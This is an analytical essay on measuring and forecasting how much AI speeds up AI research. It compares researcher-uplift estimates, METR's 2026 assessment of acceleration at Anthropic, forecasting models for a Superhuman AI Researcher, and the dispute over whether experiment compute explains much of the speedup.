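The conversion uses 96 of METR's 228 tasks. Tadepalli dropped 66 software actions that take less than a minute and another 66 tasks that no person had completed in a timed attempt. The second exclusion keeps guessed times out of the data, but it also removes most of METR's longest tasks. This probably makes long tasks look rarer than they are, which raises k and makes each doubling of the horizon seem to automate more.

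The estimates of k also change with the length at which the tail begins.

| Data | k | Remaining work automated by each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR tasks over 1 hour | 0.52 | 30% |
| METR tasks over 2 hours | 0.73 | 40% |
| METR tasks over 4 hours | 1.31 | 60% |
| Open-source software issues over 4 hours | 1.87 | 73% |

A true Pareto distribution would give the same k at every starting point, apart from sampling noise. The steady rise in k suggests that the distribution has a different shape or that the data leave out long tasks. The best agents' horizon is already longer than any of the measured tasks, so the calibration includes no data on the tasks agents are currently learning to do.

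The figure for open-source issues is also likely too high, because the researchers who collected the data asked developers for issues that would take at most two hours. GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, provides some support for the central value. Its longest task took 605 hours, and its published figures imply a k of 1.34. However, those figures weight tasks equally rather than by length, and few of the occupations resemble AI research.

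The conversion is a poor guide to the current level of automation. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the working time in the 96 tasks. With k at 1.31, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would leave people less than 4% of the work. That is hard to believe, because AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research three months before METR reported such a horizon. Tadepalli uses only the growth rate, so a constant error in the level doesn't affect the result. But a gap this large suggests that something besides task length keeps people doing the work.

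Agents fail at some tasks well below their horizon and succeed at others above it, which the assumption of a single threshold rules out. Tadepalli points out that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, so the choice of success rate doesn't affect the result. That addresses reliability, but some tasks may be short and still too hard for AI, such as choosing a research direction, which might take an expert an afternoon. If 5% of research time goes to such tasks and AI never learns them, the share left to people stops falling at 5%, and the capability condition eventually fails however long the horizon gets. Research effort could still grow enormously before then.

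### The missing experiments

This model treats compute only as a way to run AI researchers. Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and says the model leaves it out. Only the upper end of the range for research inputs, 1.15 a year, counts past growth in experiment compute. Using that value lowers the central efficiency return to 0.80.

The correction is too small to allow an explosion on fixed chips, because experiment compute would stop growing. Tadepalli's figure of 1.15 implies that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If labour and experiment compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with those weights, only labour, with a weight of one-third, can grow, and an explosion would require an efficiency return above 3. Davidson's argument that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper would lower that requirement, perhaps back to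 1.

Cunningham and colleagues model both experiment compute and inference compute. In their calibration, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. They show that, if companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the increase per point equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by a number they put at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Inference would therefore have to take between half and all of the research budget for the increase to reach 15%. The comparison with Tadepalli's formula is rough, because theirs leaves less room for AI to take over new kinds of task. A company could check the spending share from its own accounts.

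The model also leaves out AI that is better than people. It treats an AI with far better research taste than any human as only a cheaper way to choose experiments, so the AI Futures Model's taste-only singularity can't happen in this model. This omission makes an explosion look less likely. Leaving out experiments has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

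## How much a faster engineer speeds up AI progress

A company whose engineers produce eight times as much code improves its AI less than eight times as fast, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and research also needs compute for experiments. AI also improves through larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make those runs larger. A model that starts from agents' autonomy therefore has to convert faster coding into faster research, then into faster software progress, and finally into faster AI progress, with some of the speedup lost at each step.

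### From code to research

In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic merged on average eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated what it would mean for research if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this gives

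U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.8

M is the growth in code output, β is the share of time that coding used to take, and U is researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.8 means AI helps as much as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything would.

The result barely changes with σ, which here measures how easily code can substitute for other research work. If σ is low, researchers shift time to other work as their coding gets faster. Code output could then have grown eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for other work.

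| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

*Kwa's estimates for an eightfold increase in code*

This stability is partly a coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when output has grown about 7.4-fold. The uplift depends much more on the assumed share of working time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose one-half because it was roughly the median answer of the people he asked. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

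The eightfold figure is also evidence against the strictest form of the weak-link argument. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, infinitely fast coding could at most double the output of each. A company could narrow down σ further by recording how its researchers now spend their time, one of the measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

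AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code more than writing high-stakes code, where mistakes matter more. Kwa's second version allows for this. If low-stakes code used to take half of coding time, AI might now write it 23 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Uplift is then 2.5, and other plausible splits give 2.3 to 2.7.

The new code may also be worth less per line. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a project when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83 puts the growth in Anthropic's real output at 4.4-fold and lowers uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page displaying a project's task list. Kwa considers all this and arrives at a central estimate of 2.5 for uplift. His colleague Nate Rush thought the real increase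 in code might be only about 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of 1.6 by the same formula. But if AI makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.8 rises to 3.2.

### From research to software progress

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates the speed of software progress as

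P = L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both relative to the start. If labour becomes four times as fast and compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement. He considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give 1.5 or 2.6 instead of 2.1. He also expects the formula to work only for increases of less than about 30-fold, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of full automation.

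L measures how fast people work, and making everyone four times as fast speeds up progress much more than hiring four times as many people. With the AI Futures Model's duplication penalty for coders, quadrupling staff counts as only doubling L, which makes software progress 1.5 times as fast. This matters because companies often describe their agents as if they were extra staff.

Growth in experiment compute can outweigh the gain from labour. Kwa considers a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research then goes 5.1 times as fast, with a factor of 2.5 from compute and only 2.0 from labour. Crediting the whole speedup to AI researchers would greatly overestimate their effect.

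### From software to AI progress

The last step adds the growth of training compute. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs:

overall speedup = (2/3 × P) + 1/3

With P at 2.1, AI progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

| Starting estimate | Research labour | Software progress | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
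| Kwa, mostly low-stakes code | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Kwa, all code alike | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| Needed to double AI progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

*Speedups at each step, with Greenblatt's constants and no growth in experiment compute*

An eightfold increase in code therefore makes AI progress only about 50% faster. Even that figure depends on the share of progress that comes from software. *AI 2027* puts this share at half. Labour would then have to become 7.4 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

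Anthropic thinks a doubling of overall progress is much further away. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives the average uplift reported by staff as about 4. The company estimated that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40. Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe. By hand calculation, it implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, slightly below his plausible range. But METR's simpler model uses a middle value of about 0.21, so Anthropic's estimate is not absurd. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, and it may think that its staff's answers overstate uplift.

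### Three meanings of uplift

People who say AI makes them four times as productive can mean uplift on the tasks they did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, or uplift in the value of their work (METR, 2026).

In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents and code changes, both of which are needed. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. In an eight-hour day without AI, the engineer writes four documents and 0.8 code changes. The same work would take 4.8 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.7. In an eight-hour day with AI, the engineer writes four documents and four code changes, which would take 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. The value of the day's work rises 2.2-fold.

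Under METR's assumptions, uplift in value always lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that now takes less time. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it includes what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have spent the time on without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says this kind of work wouldn't have happened without AI, so it would be wrong to count them as four years of saved labour.

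The three-step conversion has to start from uplift in value. A survey that measures uplift on new tasks gives too high a starting number, and the error carries through every later step.

### METR's developer experiments

Experiments can measure AI's effect on speed without relying on people's own estimates. In METR's first one, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). Willison notes that the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The tools have since changed so much that the slowdown figure is out of date. METR (2025) already considered the slowdown a less robust finding than the inaccuracy of people's estimates.

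A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first experiment, making them 1.2 times as fast, and by 4% for new developers, making them 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. A participant in the first experiment described a similar habit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. Developers who ran several agents at once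 also had trouble recording how long each task took.

Taken at face value, the results support later dates for automation. Starting the AI Futures Project's extrapolation of coding uplift at 1.04 instead of 2 delays the Automated Coder by almost two years. But the experiment is weak evidence about mid-2026. Code output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to eight times its old level two quarters later, so most of the increase came after the period METR studied.

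### What workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, partly because experiments had become so difficult. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Such a gap would appear if people used AI for many tasks that matter little.

The value figures fit METR's simpler model well, since automation in that model multiplies research labour by 1.3 to 2 in January 2026. Kwa's later estimate of 2.8 for Anthropic corresponds to AI doing about 65% of the work. The model's middle case doesn't reach that level until spring 2027, so if Kwa is right, Anthropic was about a year ahead of it.

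But there are good reasons to distrust the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's experiment, though those developers were a different group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how badly earlier participants had misjudged their speed.

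### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees for its February 2026 risk report, asking whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticises the company for following up only with the five people whose answers suggested more risk. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, but based this on other evidence.

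The figure of 4 comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff about Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked how much more they produced than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. If they answered accurately, 4 would be the uplift on old tasks, and the gain in value would be at least as large. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about their current tasks instead, which would make the figure too high. Anthropic also expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, but found the overall claim plausible.

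Greenblatt guessed 1.55 and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe 4, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. His guess is based on no better measurement than the poll, but the size of that change shows why the definition of uplift matters so much to forecasters.

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff credited it with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan instead of making its own discovery. This supports the view that choosing what research to do is harder to automate than doing it.

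### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure had reached 5.7 by November.

If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research labour in August would have been 4.1 times that of its human staff. If the agents are treated as extra staff and the AI Futures Model's duplication penalty is applied, that increase is equivalent to making everyone twice as fast, which would make AI progress about 1.3 times as fast. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because agents do some things much faster than people and waste hours on others.

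The rest of OpenAI's data suggest that autonomy was still a constraint. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced. But each active researcher was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began keeping track in January 2025. A model that assumes abundant coding labour predicts this sort of gain, but more chips would also produce it, and OpenAI's compute had grown significantly over the same period.

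OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, and thinks compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. This view fits Greenblatt's formula but doesn't test its exponents, because OpenAI didn't report how much faster its algorithms were improving. METR avoided most of the conversion in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by measuring the pace of improvement directly.

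## The 2026 acceleration at Anthropic as a test of the models

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR look through its records for signs that AI was speeding up its research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

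METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x. All the models of research automation have implications for this speedup, so the estimate tests them, but imprecisely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

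### What METR measured

The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well.

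METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so its analysis includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the same rate before and after it. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

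With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR's time horizons, which also cover several companies, fit the lower figure better. They were doubling about every 110 days in November, compared with 131 days for the period since 2023, so they were growing only 1.2 times as fast. The tasks had changed in between, but a doubling of the pace should have cut the doubling time to about 66 days.

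METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably a large part of it in late 2025. These two guesses are slightly hard to reconcile. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and then held steady, AI's contribution must have grown during the year about as fast as the other factors faded. The pace may instead have kept rising, in which case a single average for the year understates the current pace.

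Anthropic's public risk report in August gave a similar estimate, putting the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

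### A result the AI Futures Project had given less than 4%

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Counting only 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives the same number. By their estimate, this put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%, even with the parameters of Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

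In response, they first ran the August model many times with its parameter ranges unchanged and discarded every simulation in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In the median case, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

Most of those simulations had also accelerated very suddenly. When the forecasters required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, the predicted date moved later, because growth between the two months was slower than in a typical simulation that had met the November requirement. Even so, a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the part of the speedup above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months.

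Filtering is the right procedure if the model is sound and only its parameters are uncertain. It is much less reliable when so few runs survive. A model that lacks a mechanism can still reach 1.7 in a few runs where AI has implausibly good research taste, and the new forecast is then based on those runs.

The forecasters also tried several simpler methods, most of which leave out any further speedup from automation.

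| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Software uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | during 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

*Forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, November 2026*

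One of the two taste forecasts includes uncertainty about the parameters and the other ignores it, but they are only two months apart. The July date for software uplift rests on the assumption that AI contributed nothing a year earlier, so the whole speedup happened within 12 months. The December date is based on the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an acceleration, which is the point in dispute.

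The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic supplied. The automation forecast also depends on which curve is drawn through its two data points, which show the share of research led by Claude rising from 1% to 26% in five months. If the ratio of AI-led to other work keeps growing at the same rate, as on an S-curve, AI will lead 99% of research by April 2027. If instead the share that AI doesn't lead keeps shrinking at a constant rate, AI won't reach 99% until late 2032.

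All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

### Why the model missed

Lifland and colleagues considered changing the model's parameter values and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate changes concerns coding as AI approaches the Automated Coder milestone.

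A hand calculation with their equations suggests that a fairly small error about coding would be enough. If software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, software progress must be 2.05 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. AI with the taste of a median researcher supplies a factor of 1.12, and the rest has to come from more experiments. With equal weights on coding and compute, that requires coding to be about 3.6 times as fast as without AI, or 4.6 times as fast if taste contributes nothing.

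Kokotajlo's August values imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November, which gives an overall speedup of 1.4 to 1.5. A speedup of 1.7 would require an uplift of 4, or somewhat more, because this calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But the difference between 2.5 and 4 is well within the disagreement over how to measure uplift, so the miss doesn't by itself discredit the model's structure. Alternatively, AI may not have been responsible for the full 1.7.

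### Cotra's inversion

Most estimates of AI's effect start with how much faster researchers work and end with how much faster AI improves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) instead infers the researchers' speedup from the faster improvement in AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The first step is from overall progress to software. If software normally supplies two-thirds of the growth in effective compute and training compute keeps its old pace, doubling the total requires software progress to be

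(2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5

times as fast. If software normally supplies half, the answer is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and about AI's share of it.

The second step is to calculate how much labour the faster software progress implies. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that weights labour and experiment compute equally, so the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times the labour, meaning the same researchers do everything four to nine times as fast.

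Diminishing returns raise the required labour uplift further, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and the old growth in staff and compute was only enough to sustain the old pace. Cotra thinks the uplift might have to be about 10 after several months at the new pace, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

How much this last step adds depends on the returns to software research. Suppose software normally triples every year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then 2.3 times as good as it would otherwise have been. If r is about 3.2, the AI Futures Project's value for the difficulty of ideas, labour must be 10.5 times as fast to keep up the pace, which is close to Cotra's figure. If r is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central value, labour must be about 25 times as fast.

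Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but the two numbers are less comparable than they seem. Brinsa says the 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. Brinsa also says METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported gains in value only about half to two-thirds as large as their gains in speed. Applying that ratio to 12 would give about 6 to 8.

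The starting point is uncertain too. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration implies a labour uplift of 2 to 16, before accounting for diminishing returns. The all-developer estimate of 1.4 gives an uplift of 2.6, almost the same as Kwa's July estimate for Anthropic, which would mean that researchers were no faster in October than he thought they were in July.

### What the inversion implies for the other models

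Other assumptions about labour and compute give very different answers from Cotra's.

| Assumption | Software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's labour exponent, 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Cotra's labour exponent, 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| σ = 0.7, equal weights | 5.4 | 12 | 26 |
| METR's simpler model, exponent 0.21 | 27 | 79 | 187 |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | no amount is enough | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

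*Labour uplift needed if experiment compute stays on its old path, before diminishing returns*

If experiment compute stayed on its old path, the acceleration rules out the bottom row of the table and nearly rules out the row above it. In METR's simpler model, AI would have to do 96% of research to produce even the smallest of these speedups, while METR's January estimate of that share was between a quarter and a half. The manufacturing estimate of σ, 0.7, is consistent with the acceleration only if staff are about 12 times as fast or the acceleration is at the low end of the range. A severe shortage of experiments is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's attribution, unless Anthropic also gained a lot of experiment compute.

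The result also fits poorly with models in which autonomy comes first. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI working alone couldn't yet contribute much to the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life". Research sped up anyway, because agents helped people who were still directing the work. If only the 26% of research that Claude led in August counts as automated, the ceiling on research effort is between 1.4 and 2.2, far below Cotra's estimate of 4 to 9. Counting everything on which Claude at least collaborated gives a ceiling of 10 or more. If Cotra is roughly right, most of AI's value so far has come from work that a count of autonomous projects leaves out.

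Models based on training compute differ in whether they can accommodate the acceleration. METR ruled out a faster build-up of training compute, so a forecaster who had only extrapolated the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration. Davidson's takeoff model can accommodate it because automation speeds up software research in that model, but *GATE* can't because its AI workers do no software research.

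The test provides little evidence about the ideas-based models. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so one year of faster progress can't show whether each doubling of software will take less time than the last without more chips.

### If experiment compute grew too

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), Tadepalli questions the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old path. Tadepalli argues that AI gave Anthropic a strong reason to increase experiment compute, because chips become more valuable when researchers can test more ideas.

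Greenblatt's formula from Redwood Research makes this precise:

P = L^0.55 × K^0.45

Labour (L) and experiment compute (K) are measured here relative to their old trends. The extra progress from one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/K)^0.55. If AI doubles L and K stays the same, an extra unit of compute adds 46% more progress than before. A company that can buy compute at a constant price should then keep buying until K has doubled too and L/K is back to its old value.

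If both inputs grow by a factor u, then

P = u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the speedup comes from labour and 45% from compute. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and allowed 20% for everything else. If that 80% includes both contributions, AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%) and compute for 36%.

The two readings require very different things to have happened inside Anthropic.

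| | Labour alone | Compute in step with labour |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 3.7 | 2.05 |
| Experiment compute | 1 | 2.05 |
| Software progress | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Overall progress | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Overall progress from AI labour by itself | 1.7 | 1.3 |

*Two ways to reach 1.7 with Greenblatt's constants, relative to the old trends and before diminishing returns*

On Tadepalli's account, the acceleration is much less surprising, because a speedup of 1.3 from AI labour is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. A labour uplift of about 2 is also closer to Kwa's July estimate of 2.5 than to the 12 from the staff polls. Filtering the AI Futures Model's simulations for a speedup of 1.3 instead of 1.7 would keep far more ordinary ones and presumably give a later date.

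METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't resolve the objection, because final training runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If Anthropic's budget is roughly similar, it could have doubled its experiments without its training runs growing any faster.

Some of METR's interviews also point towards compute. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes another who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". More experiments usually need more chips, although AI may also have reduced the compute each one needs. A third researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, which would fit neither reading.

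### Replies to Tadepalli

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute is constant. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers, and both options get more expensive the more chips it needs. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. The formula gives the same result. At that cost, a company whose labour uplift is u increases experiment compute by a factor of only u^0.29, and labour supplies 81% of the part that labour and compute together explain.

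A 2.5-fold rise in cost per doubling is steep, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company gives up when it moves chips to research. If labour and compute are complements, Tadepalli finds that AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its compute. This delay could bring AI's share to 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli considers that implausible because AI companies constantly review how they allocate compute. METR's figure would also hold if labour had 90% of the weight in the formula, but AI companies seem to spend more on R&D compute than on staff, which suggests that labour's weight is below 55%.

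METR's best defence, which Tadepalli offers as a charitable reading of the 80%, is that it may have meant something different by "due to AI". If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth buying, then without AI neither the labour nor the compute contribution would have occurred, and crediting both to AI is correct. This reading resolves the disagreement about the past but not the one about the future, because Cotra's inversion and the filtered simulations both treat the whole effect as labour. If compute supplied nearly half of it, better AI will keep having the same effect only while the company can keep adding chips.

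This also matters for regulation. Tadepalli thinks the result strengthens the case for limits on R&D compute. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided the speedup is plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, but this is much less clear on Tadepalli's figures.

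### What the redacted data would have to show

The most useful evidence would be a monthly record of Anthropic's experiment compute since early 2024, kept separate from final training runs and from the inference compute that runs its agents, because that inference counts as research labour. METR's attribution and Cotra's inversion hold up if experiment compute in October 2026 was close to its old trend, while Tadepalli is right if it was about twice as high as the trend implied. Growth alone would not distinguish between these views, because experiment compute was already growing before the acceleration.

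METR probably saw some of the evidence needed. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence that METR could not describe in public. The estimates of algorithmic progress would test Cotra's first step by showing whether software was improving two to three times as fast. They couldn't separate the effect of labour from that of compute, because both readings predict the same software progress.

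Records of individual experiments could help show whether AI labour or compute drove the acceleration. If AI labour caused nearly all of it, researchers should have got more progress out of the same total compute, by running smaller tests, stopping failures sooner or choosing better ideas. If the acceleration instead required a matching increase in compute, progress per unit of experiment compute should have stayed about the same, after adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. An acceleration that followed the internal release of each new model would also suggest that labour mattered more, while one that followed the opening of new clusters would suggest that compute did.

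Even full disclosure might not settle the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR reported no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months, but both sides would expect this if Anthropic can keep buying chips.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have shown whether capabilities research had gained compute faster than the rest of the company. In September, Anthropic had proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that AI companies should make public. If the published figures went back to 2024 and separated experiments from training and inference, outsiders could tell whether the labour uplift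 was about 4 or about 2.
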